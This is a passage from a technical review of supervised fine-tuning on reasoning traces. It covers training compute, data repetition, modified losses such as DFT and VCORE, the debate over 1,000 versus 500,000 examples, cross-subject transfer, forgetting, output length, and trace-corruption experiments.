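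| 1,000 to 3,160 | 0.00002 | 96 | 7 |
| 3,160 to 31,600 | 0.00004 | 128 | 5 |
| Over 31,600 | 0.00008 | 512 | 5 |

Guha and colleagues preferred large batches and high learning rates, but large batches give too few updates when the dataset is small. Five passes over 31,600 examples give about 1,230 updates with a batch size of 128, but only about 310 with 512. For the largest datasets they also used packing, which saves time by putting several short examples into one sequence. In their tests, packing had mixed effects on scores and did no general harm. Hugging Face had found that packing lowered scores, which Guha and colleagues attribute to an implementation that cut long traces into pieces.

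Memory limits the length of the traces. *Think-at-Hard* (2025), a paper on model design, discarded traces over about 8,000 tokens and still had to halve the maximum sequence length when training 4-billion-parameter models. Its 100,000 examples contained 480 million tokens, an average of 4,800 each. OpenThoughts3's traces average more than twice that.

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate the computation for OpenThinker3-7B. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the predictions and four to work out the adjustments. With 7 billion parameters and roughly 70 billion tokens over five passes, that comes to

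$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}$$

By the same rule, generating the traces with QwQ-32B took about 0.9 × 10²¹ operations, since generating text needs only the first two of the six operations. The model card, *OpenThinker3 7B*, reports 48 hours of training on "512 A100 nodes". A node usually holds several GPUs, but the card's settings list 512 devices, so the run probably used 512 GPUs for about 24,600 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $49,000. In theory, those GPUs could have done about nine times as much arithmetic as the rule gives for training. The gap comes partly from work the rule leaves out, such as relating distant tokens in long traces, and partly from time lost moving data between GPUs.

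Other runs were much smaller. The model card *OpenThinker 7B* gives the figures for an earlier model in that series. *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025) presents another large trace dataset and gives the figures for two more models.

| Model | Hardware | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 32 H100 | 20 | 640 |
| OmniThought, 7 billion parameters | 64 A800 | 26 | 1,664 |
| OmniThought, 32 billion parameters | 64 A800 | 140 | 8,960 |
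| OpenThinker3-7B | 512 A100 | 48 | 24,576 |

The GPU types differ in speed, so these totals are only a rough comparison.

### Repeating a small dataset

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that for a fixed number of updates, training repeatedly on fewer examples worked better than training once on many. This contradicts the usual advice to prefer new examples.

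The experiments started from Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, all base models with no instruction tuning. The training data came from the SFT set for Olmo 3, which covers math, code, instruction following and general chat. Subsets ranged from 200 to 51,200 examples, all complete traces of up to 10,000 tokens, and each subset contained all the smaller ones. The batch size was one, so the number of updates equalled the number of examples times the number of passes, and it was capped at 51,200. Each combination of subset size and number of passes was a separate run from the base model. Each model's learning rate was chosen by testing a single pass over all 51,200 examples, which should have favoured the single pass if anything.

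The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA when every run had 51,200 updates. The last column gives the share of training tokens that Olmo3-7B ranked first among all possible next tokens, a measure of memorisation.

| Passes × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Tokens Olmo3-7B predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
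| 4 × 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Olmo3-7B more than doubled its accuracy with 1/32 of the data. Its pass@k also rose, from 40.1% to 73.7%. Accuracy stopped improving at about the time the model had memorised its training set, and it then fell for the two Qwen models. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop training.

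By the usual measure, these models were overfitting badly. With more passes over the data, the loss on the training examples approached zero while the loss on held-out traces rose. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pretraining, where each further repetition of the data raises the loss by more than the last. A model can still get better at solving problems with its own traces while getting worse at predicting someone else's. Repetition also did not cause extra forgetting. Olmo3-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell less after many passes over 200 examples than after one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates.

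Much of the gain came from learning to finish. After a single pass Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its responses within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished response has no answer to score. A breakdown for GPQA shows how much this matters:

| Passes × examples | Responses finished | Correct, of all responses | Correct, of finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
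| 1 × 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 × 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy among finished responses hardly changed. The model's reasoning may still have improved, since the few responses it finished after one pass may have been to easier questions. But GPQA questions have four options, so even a guess at the end of a trace is right a quarter of the time.

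Kopiczko and colleagues also tested whether the traces need to be correct. They had Qwen3-8B solve math problems, separated its traces by whether the final answer was correct, and trained Olmo3-7B on each group. After 16 passes over 400 examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the model trained on correct answers. This fits the OpenThoughts result that filtering out wrong answers helped a small student model little. However, the two groups contained different problems, and those in the wrong-answer group were presumably harder. The benefit of training on harder problems could have hidden some harm from the wrong answers.

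Because the comparison holds the number of updates fixed, it shows how to use a small training budget but not whether 400 examples are enough when more training is possible. Each run processed at most 51,200 examples, counting repeats, compared with six million for OpenThinker3-7B, whose developers saw many scores still rising at a million different examples. Batch size also matters, because one pass over 51,200 examples would take only 100 updates at a batch size of 512. Kopiczko and colleagues tested only a batch size of one.

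More data also helped when the teacher was good. With traces from Qwen3-8B, going from 400 to 1,600 examples at 16 passes each raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1% to 35.5%. With traces from Qwen3-0.6B, the average stayed at about 21%. The larger sets also got four times as many updates, so the extra examples may not account for all of the gain.

### What repetition does to later training

Developers often train a reasoning model again, and this can erode skills it learned from heavily repeated examples. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to math problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each, with the same number of updates. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell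 from 95.4% to 86.0%, while the other stayed at about 95%. Twenty updates on similar instructions at three times the learning rate brought the first copy down to 59.3%.

A third copy was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution each time, and it lost no accuracy. So the damage came from repeating the text, not from having few problems. OpenThoughts3 partly applies this remedy by including sixteen answers per question, although its developers then made five passes over them. After the damage, five updates with 160 new reasoning examples restored almost all the lost accuracy.

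Sheikh's base model already solved 94.7% of the test problems, so training had little room to improve it. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it is unknown whether full fine-tuning has the same weakness. The number of passes that causes harm varies from model to model. After about three passes, the 9-billion-parameter model lost little accuracy in the harsher tests, but a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano each lost much of their accuracy in one of them.

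### Changing the loss

Since the standard loss pushes hardest on tokens the student finds unlikely, several researchers have tried pushing less on them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from a comparison with reinforcement learning. Mathematically, SFT is equivalent to letting the model write its own text, rewarding it only for an exact match with the teacher's, and dividing that reward by the probability of the match. An unlikely response therefore gets an enormous weight. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability:

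$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here p is the probability of the target token, and sg means that training treats that factor as a constant. Li and colleagues tested this loss under another name, along with a simpler change that ignores every token with a probability below 0.2. For the three tokens from the start of the section, the push on each target token's score becomes:

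| Probability of target token | Standard loss | DFT | Ignoring tokens below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |

The gains were large when models trained on short math solutions. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 of them, and its average score on five math benchmarks rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with standard SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, the average was 22.7% with the standard loss and 38.2% when ignoring unlikely tokens.

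DFT's advantage over the standard loss depends on how much the model already knows. Li and colleagues found almost no difference between the two in medicine, where the models gave the training text an average probability of about 0.5. The standard loss did better on puzzles with letters drawn in text characters, where that average was about 0.01. DFT gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so a model that finds nearly every token unlikely can't learn much from it.

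VCORE, a method from Gong and colleagues, weights tokens by a different signal. At each update, it takes a tiny trial step to reduce the loss on a second random batch, then measures how much that step lowers the loss on each token in the first batch. Tokens that improve most get more weight, on the theory that learning them also helps elsewhere. VCORE then rescales the whole update, because concentrating the weight on a few tokens would otherwise make training unstable.

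Gong and colleagues compared these losses on long traces from DeepSeek-R1, using three Qwen3 models and a Llama model. Averaged over the models and benchmarks, standard SFT scored 29.0%, DFT 30.0% and VCORE 31.0%. Dropping a random 80% of the trace tokens from the loss gave 28.8%, close to the score for standard SFT. But the models averaged 28.2% before fine-tuning, so standard SFT added only 0.8 points, which left little for a better loss to improve. The runs were also short, with one pass over 3,200 examples per subject for the Qwen3 models.

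DFT's gain may also be smaller here because long traces teach the student to reconsider its work. A student that rarely does this will give "Wait" a low probability, so DFT reduces that token's weight in training. Yu and colleagues point out that a token's probability alone isn't enough to tell a hard but important step from noise. Some newer methods therefore also use the student's uncertainty. When the student spreads its probability over many tokens, the target may be just one of several reasonable continuations. The target is more likely to contain something the student hasn't learned if the student strongly favours a different token.

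## How much ability the training adds

SFT on reasoning traces can raise a model's contest-mathematics score by 50 points and leave its general-knowledge score almost unchanged. Calculating a gain requires the model's score before training, which DeepSeek didn't publish for its six distilled models. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) names four of the starting models, including Qwen2.5-32B and the math-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Other researchers have tested the chat versions of the same or closely related models, and those scores can be used as substitutes.

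### Gains over the starting model

In the table, the starting scores for DeepSeek's student models come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025). The last three rows are SFT-only runs from Hwang and colleagues (2026) and from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). MATH-500 is a set of 500 contest problems, most of them easier than AIME's.

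| Starting model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 800,000 (DeepSeek) | 26.7% → 72.6% | 84.0% → 94.3% | 49.0% → 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 800,000 (DeepSeek) | ? → 55.5% | 69.7% → 92.8% | 34.1% → 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 800,000 (DeepSeek) | ? → 50.4% | 49.1% → 89.1% | 29.0% → 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 (s1K-1.1) | 26.7% → 64.4% | 84.0% → 94.1% | 49.0% → 62.0% |
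| Qwen3-8B-Base | 100,000 (OpenThoughts3) | 12.0% → 50.0% | 76.8% → 93.5% | 39.7% → 53.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 20,480 (math only) | 14.7% → 66.0% | 77.8% → 95.1% | 44.1% → 63.3% |

The starting scores are uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct one attempt per AIME problem and got 26.7%. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) averaged 16 attempts by the same model and got 16.5%. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student therefore gained either 46 or 56 points, depending on which baseline is used.

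Some of the gain might also come from learning to answer in the expected form, since a base model has had no practice at answering questions. Ren and colleagues tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter student on only the worked summaries and answers from their 20,480 examples, without the traces. It scored 17.0% on AIME and 48.3% on GPQA. Answering practice therefore accounted for about 2 of the 51 points gained on AIME and 4 of the 19 gained on GPQA, and the rest came from the traces.

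The gains are smaller on tests of broad knowledge. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and SuperGPQA has about 26,500 at graduate level. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.8% on MMLU-Pro and 29.8% on SuperGPQA, while the Qwen chat model of the same size scored 56.5% and 29.5%. DeepSeek started from the math version of that Qwen model, which may have been weaker in other subjects, so the training could have added more than the difference in scores.

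### A thousand examples or half a million

*LIMO* and *s1* appeared within weeks of DeepSeek-R1, and both reported that about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough. For *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of math problems. They dropped those that a 7-billion-parameter math model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that even R1 and similar models often failed to solve, which left 817. They collected several solutions to each problem, mostly from reasoning models, and picked well-organised ones that included checks of the work. Training on these solutions raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its average over ten benchmarks from 49.9% to 72.8%.

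Ye and colleagues concluded that a model with enough mathematics in its pretraining already has the ability to solve hard problems, and that a few good examples show it how to use that ability. As evidence, they trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size but was pretrained on less mathematics, and of lower quality, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME.

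Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They then drew 1,000 of these, each time picking a subject at random and favouring longer traces within it. Like Ye and colleagues, they argued that the ability is "already present" and that fine-tuning activates it. They graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces as correct.

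| Training set for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Training on the full set took 394 GPU-hours, compared with 7 for the chosen set, and the resulting model solved one more of the 30 AIME problems. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit from the extra data. Muennighoff and colleagues also left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match DeepSeek's 800,000.

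*NaturalThoughts*, from Meta, suggests the opposite. Its questions come from NaturalReasoning, which has 2.8 million questions in science, engineering, medicine, law, economics and other fields. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, drew random subsets of 1,000 to 500,000 examples, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. They also trained it on LIMO, s1K and parts of OpenThoughts3.

| Training set | Examples | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
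|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.0% | 49.1% | 47.7% |
| LIMO | 817 | 34.0% | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| s1K | 1,000 | 36.9% | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 1,000 | 37.1% | 57.8% | 56.6% |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 10,000 | 37.6% | 61.3% | 57.8% |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 100,000 | 42.5% | 67.5% | 59.8% |
| NaturalThoughts, random | 500,000 | 48.3% | 72.3% | 61.9% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 10,000 | 33.9% | 72.3% | 58.2% |
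| OpenThoughts3 | 100,000 | 37.8% | 82.2% | 59.0% |

A thousand random examples did as well as s1K, so s1K's careful selection didn't improve scores at that size. Scores kept rising as the training set grew to 500,000 examples. Selection helped somewhat at intermediate sizes. With 100,000 examples, choosing questions on which R1 and a model without long traces disagreed raised the GPQA score from 42.5% to 45.2%, but at 500,000 the random set beat that method on all four tests.

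The same results also offer some support for the opposing view. The first 1,000 random examples, out of 500,000, produced about 40% of the total gain on GPQA and MATH-500 and over 60% on MMLU-Pro.

### What explains the disagreement

How much ability the training adds depends a good deal on the starting model. LIMO's examples added 15 points on MATH-500 to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which started at 79.4%, but only 7 to the Llama model, which had far more room to improve. Li and colleagues also trained the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 random examples raised its MATH-500 score by 2 points, compared with 10 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and its GPQA score by 4, compared with 5. A strong model thus needs less data for mathematics, but the extra examples helped it nearly as much in science.

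The subject of the training examples matters at least as much as their number. On MATH-500, training on 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples worked exactly as well as training on 500,000 from NaturalThoughts. On GPQA, however, it took 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples to match 10,000 from NaturalThoughts. The full OpenThoughts3 set is 71% mathematics, whereas Li and colleagues say that most NaturalThoughts questions look nothing like the math tests. A dataset of half a million examples can therefore include few that are relevant to a given subject. *LIMO* and *s1* used training sets made largely of mathematics and reported mainly mathematics results, and a small set is most likely to do well under those conditions.

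The number of passes explains little. Li and colleagues made ten passes over 1,000 examples, six over 10,000 and eight over the larger sets. The GPU-hours in *s1* imply about as many passes over 59,000 examples as over 1,000. But total training differs, since ten passes over 1,000 examples make 10,000 readings and eight passes over 500,000 make 4 million. Neither study gave the small set as much training as the large one. Ren and colleagues came closer, with eight passes and 640 updates in each of two runs, one on 20,480 examples and the other on about 2,500. The larger set scored 4 points higher on AIME and 3 on GPQA, a modest gain for eight times the data (and eight times the text per update).

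*LIMO* offers only weak evidence that a small dataset works better than a large one, because its large-dataset run was probably undertrained or badly configured. In that run, Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on OpenThoughts-114K and got an average of 58.3%, well below LIMO's 72.8%. The OpenThoughts model scored only 80.6% on MATH-500, while Bespoke-Stratos-32B scored 93.0% by the figures in *s1*. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Bespoke-Stratos-32B started from the same model and used 17,000 traces from the same teacher.

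At 32 billion parameters, the dispute is mostly about the hardest problems. Hwang and colleagues trained a student on s1K-1.1, which has new traces from DeepSeek-R1. Their student matched DeepSeek's on MATH-500 and GPQA with 1/800 of the examples, but scored 8 points lower on AIME.

### Whether mathematics traces help in other subjects

Two groups ran nearly the same experiment and reached opposite conclusions. Huan, Li and colleagues (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025) and Ren and colleagues both trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on correct solutions to math problems, written by Qwen3-32B. Ren and colleagues' two runs each used 20,480 examples and 640 updates, and the run that made eight passes over its examples used a larger batch. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and HaluEval tests whether it can recognise made-up facts.

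| Test | Huan: before → after | Ren: before | Ren: one pass | Ren: eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% → 52.0% | 14.7% | 48.0% | 66.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% → 55.9% | 44.1% | 46.8% | 63.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% → 21.9% | 37.5% | 45.4% | 55.1% |
| IFEval | 69.2% → 42.3% | 64.2% | 59.8% | 68.9% |
| HaluEval | 35.7% → 2.3% | 54.7% | 75.2% | 72.8% |

Huan and colleagues concluded that SFT transfers partly to other kinds of reasoning and damages everything else. A second model, which they trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems, did not show this damage. They had seen the same pattern in more than 20 published models, using a measure they call the transferability index. For each group g of tests they averaged the relative gain, and then divided by the relative gain in mathematics:

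$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{b \in g} \frac{\text{after}_b - \text{before}_b}{\text{before}_b}$$

A negative index means that scores in the group fell. The index is sensitive to low starting scores. In the experiment above, one planning test went from 10.7% to 68.6%, which counts as a gain of 541% and far outweighs the changes on the other three tests in its group.

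Ren and colleagues argue that Huan and colleagues stopped training too early. When they tracked scores throughout training, several scores outside mathematics first fell and then recovered, ending above the starting model's. Response length rose sharply, peaked at about the time the scores were worst, and then declined. Early in training, the student had learned to write at length and pursued unproductive approaches. Later it checked its work more and reached answers sooner. The pattern also appeared with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, with code traces in place of math, and in models from other families.

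Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, though. Even after a single pass, Ren and colleagues' model had lost only 4 points on IFEval, not 27, and had gained 20 on HaluEval. HaluEval questions call for a yes or a no, so the 2.3% scored by Huan and colleagues' model is far below what guessing would give. Most likely, the model seldom produced an answer that could be scored automatically, which is a fault but not the same as forgetting facts. The two groups' scores for the untrained model also differ by 19 points, so they must have run the test differently.

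Recovery depends on the student model. Among four Qwen3 models trained on the same data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion models improved less, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics. InternLM2.5-20B, an older and weaker model despite its size, never recovered on IFEval, where its score fell from 51.1% before training to 46.9% at the end.

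How much ability the training adds also depends on the data. Ren and colleagues replaced the traces with short human-written solutions to the same problems, like those used in several earlier studies. The 14-billion-parameter model's scores then fell from 37.5% to 20.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 64.2% to 52.8% on IFEval, with little or no recovery. Researchers who trained models on such solutions may therefore have blamed SFT for the effects of poor examples.

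The gains from training on reasoning traces can also transfer between languages. LIMO contains no problems in Chinese, yet a model fine-tuned on it rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on problems from a Chinese high-school contest.

### Forgetting and factual errors

Ren and colleagues started from base models, which have few trained habits to lose, so starting from a chat model is a harder test. Li and colleagues evaluated versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on increasingly large subsets of OpenThoughts3. The MMLU-Pro score rose from 56.5% to 62.8% with 100,000 examples, then fell to 59.1% with the full 1.2 million, while the MATH-500 score kept rising. The dataset's large share of mathematics probably began to crowd out other knowledge, although others had trained and released the model that used the full dataset, so differences in training may also have contributed to the drop.

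Instruction following is a more consistent weak point. For all three models Ren and colleagues compared, training on the summaries and answers alone gave higher IFEval scores than training that also included the traces (71.7% against 68.9% for the largest Qwen model).

Some losses don't show up on ordinary benchmarks. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) examines models that combine standard attention, which lets any token draw on any earlier one, with mechanisms that need less computation. SFT on reasoning traces made two such models worse at finding a given fact in a very long text. Training on Tulu 3, an ordinary instruction dataset, did not, and often made them better at it. The proposed explanation is that each step of a trace depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training strengthens short-range connections and weakens long-range ones. This loss could matter for agents,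 which have to recall details from much earlier in a task.

Evidence on factual accuracy is limited. HaluEval scores rose by 15 to 21 points in all three of Ren and colleagues' models, but training without traces also raised the largest Qwen model's score by 16 points, so much of the gain may again come from practice at answering. Unlike HaluEval, SimpleQA tests recall, with short questions that have a single correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 30.1% for R1 against 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base. On the Chinese version, R1 did worse, with 63.7% against 68.0%. R1 also went through reinforcement learning, so these figures can't isolate the effect of SFT, but they suggest that long traces don't reliably prevent factual errors.

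### Longer outputs

Students tend to write long answers even when the question doesn't call for them. Li and colleagues prompted a student trained on full traces to answer GPQA questions without thinking, and it still wrote 5,134 tokens on average, compared with 8,741 when prompted to think. A student trained only on R1's final answers wrote 321 tokens and scored 34.0%, which was 3.6 points lower than the full-trace student scored when prompted to think.

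GPQA questions are hard, so some of that length was useful, but long reasoning is more clearly wasteful on an easy request. In a role-play example in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a user has lost a screw and asks for another. A student trained on the output of Kimi K3 reasoned for 155 tokens before replying, while one trained on that of a large Qwen model reasoned for 408. Across a whole benchmark, each student's median trace length was close to its teacher's. R1 itself uses fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1 + 1, so a dataset with enough easy questions can give students examples of short reasoning.

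Mixing full reasoning traces with answer-only examples helps. Li and colleagues kept the full trace only for the harder questions, about 36% of the total, and used just the answer for the others. The student wrote 799 tokens when told to answer directly. When told to think, it wrote less than a student trained only on full traces and scored higher, 38.9% against 37.6%. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer, and that the best length is longer for hard tasks and shorter for capable models.

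### New problems or steadier answers

A higher average can mean that the student solves problems it never solved before, or that it now succeeds more often on problems it sometimes solved already. Majority voting helps to separate the two. The model attempts a problem 64 times, and its most common answer counts as its only one. This removes much of the bad luck of a single attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* gives both scores on AIME 2024:

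| Model | Average single attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |

With voting, the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter students each solve 25 of the 30 problems. The larger student's 17-point lead without voting therefore reflects greater reliability on this exam. Reliability does not explain the gap between the students and GPT-4o, because voting barely changes GPT-4o's score. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise found that voting over 64 attempts by their starting model did not raise its score to the student's level.

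Training makes correct answers common where they had been rare or absent. Voting doesn't distinguish between rare and absent, because if a model solves a problem only once in twenty attempts, the correct answer will nearly always lose the vote. The claim that the ability is already present is about those rare successes, so testing it requires measuring pass@k with a large k before and after training.

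There is indirect evidence that some of the gain comes from knowledge the model already has. Ren and colleagues trained models on 20,000 traces of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. The traces contain a lot of trial, error and checking but no algebra or geometry. Training on them raised Qwen3-14B-Base's AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%, just over half the gain from real math traces. The model must already have had the mathematics needed for the extra problems it solved. InternLM2.5-20B, which had less prior knowledge, went from 1.7% to 2.3%. The rest of the gain from math traces required mathematical examples, but it is unclear whether those supplied new knowledge or only more relevant practice.

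### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats a common view, that distillation puts a ceiling on the student's performance. The loss function gives a reason. For a teacher T, the average loss on its responses splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(T) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

H(T) is the randomness in the teacher's writing, which the student can't change. Training can only reduce the rest of the loss, which measures the gap between the two models, so a perfect student would be a copy of its teacher and get the same score.

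Keeping only correct traces can make a student more accurate than its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time and the developer discards the incorrect traces. A student that reproduced the remaining traces perfectly would solve that problem every time. The improvement can carry over to new problems, though this is not guaranteed. It probably helped R1's stage 3 model outscore the stage 2 model that generated most of its training traces. In that case, the student was as large as the teacher and built on the same base model.

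Small student models usually score lower than their larger teachers. All six of DeepSeek's students scored lower than their teacher, R1, on AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Li and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter student scored 67.6% on GPQA, compared with R1's 71.5%. The student in *s1* scored 56.7% on AIME, one problem short of its Gemini teacher's 60.0%, with the help of a method that adds "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise stop reasoning.

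A student model is often limited more by what it can absorb from its teacher's reasoning traces than by the teacher's own score. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes five base models trained on 5,000 math solutions from each of eleven teachers. One teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged 72.7% on four math benchmarks, while its students scored between 14.5% and 54.1%. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the strongest teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 on a test of using new information in the prompt but produced the weakest student, at 19.7. A teacher in the middle of the ranking produced the best student, at 22.8.

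## What the student learns and which teachers suit it

A student might learn the facts and calculations in a trace's individual steps, or how the steps are arranged into attempts, checks and changes of direction. If most of the benefit comes from the arrangement, traces with errors are nearly as useful as correct ones, and a developer should choose a teacher more for how it reasons than for its scores.

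### Damaging the steps or their order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to separate the effects of content and arrangement. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. To compare content and arrangement, they used 4,618 correct math traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team. They damaged copies of these traces in different ways and trained the same starting model on each version.

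The researchers damaged the content by replacing digits with random ones or removing words such as "wait" and "but". To damage the arrangement, they had a language model cut each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems. In these versions, the worked solution after the trace stayed intact. The averages below cover AIME 2024 and three other sets of contest problems.

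| Training traces | Average of four tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% | 40.0% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 30.0% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% | 36.7% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 30.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% | 33.3% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 26.7% |
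| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% | 26.7% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | 13.3% |
| 67% of steps from other problems | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5% | 10.0% |

Shuffling all the steps in the training data removed the gain, and deleting or swapping steps left the student worse than before training. Students trained on the altered steps still sounded like reasoning models. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. The student trained with two thirds of the steps deleted scored lower than the starting model but used such words 45 times as often.

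Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. Their claim about structure is well supported, but the one about content is doubtful, because random digits leave more correct content in place than the percentages suggest. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so when 70% of digits are replaced, the right digit still appears in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of positions, and each wrong digit in only 7%. A student that learns these frequencies will still rank the right digit first. When every digit is replaced, all ten are equally common and the student can't learn which is right, which would explain the fall from 62.0% to 2.7%. Shuffling also damages content in a way, because a step is no longer valid if it uses a result that hasn't been derived yet.

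The smaller differences in the table mean little. For instance, removing 20% of the keywords lowered the average slightly more, to 62.3%, than removing all of them did.

A model can learn how to arrange its reasoning without being taught any new content. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) rearranged a model's own attempts at problems into traces with checks and retries, then trained the model on those traces without using a stronger teacher. Immediately after SFT, the model scored lower than it would have without that training, but after reinforcement learning it did better on harder versions of the task.

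### Text close to the student's own

A third possibility is that students learn best from text that resembles what they would have written. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written solutions with solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google chat model, as training data for students with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The solutions were much shorter than a reasoning model's traces. On MATH-500, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student reached 17% after training on the human solutions and 23% after training on the larger model's correct ones. Even the larger model's solutions with wrong answers gave 19%. Before training, the student's average loss per token was 0.86 on the human text and 0.57 on the larger model's, so the larger model's text was closer to what the student would have written.

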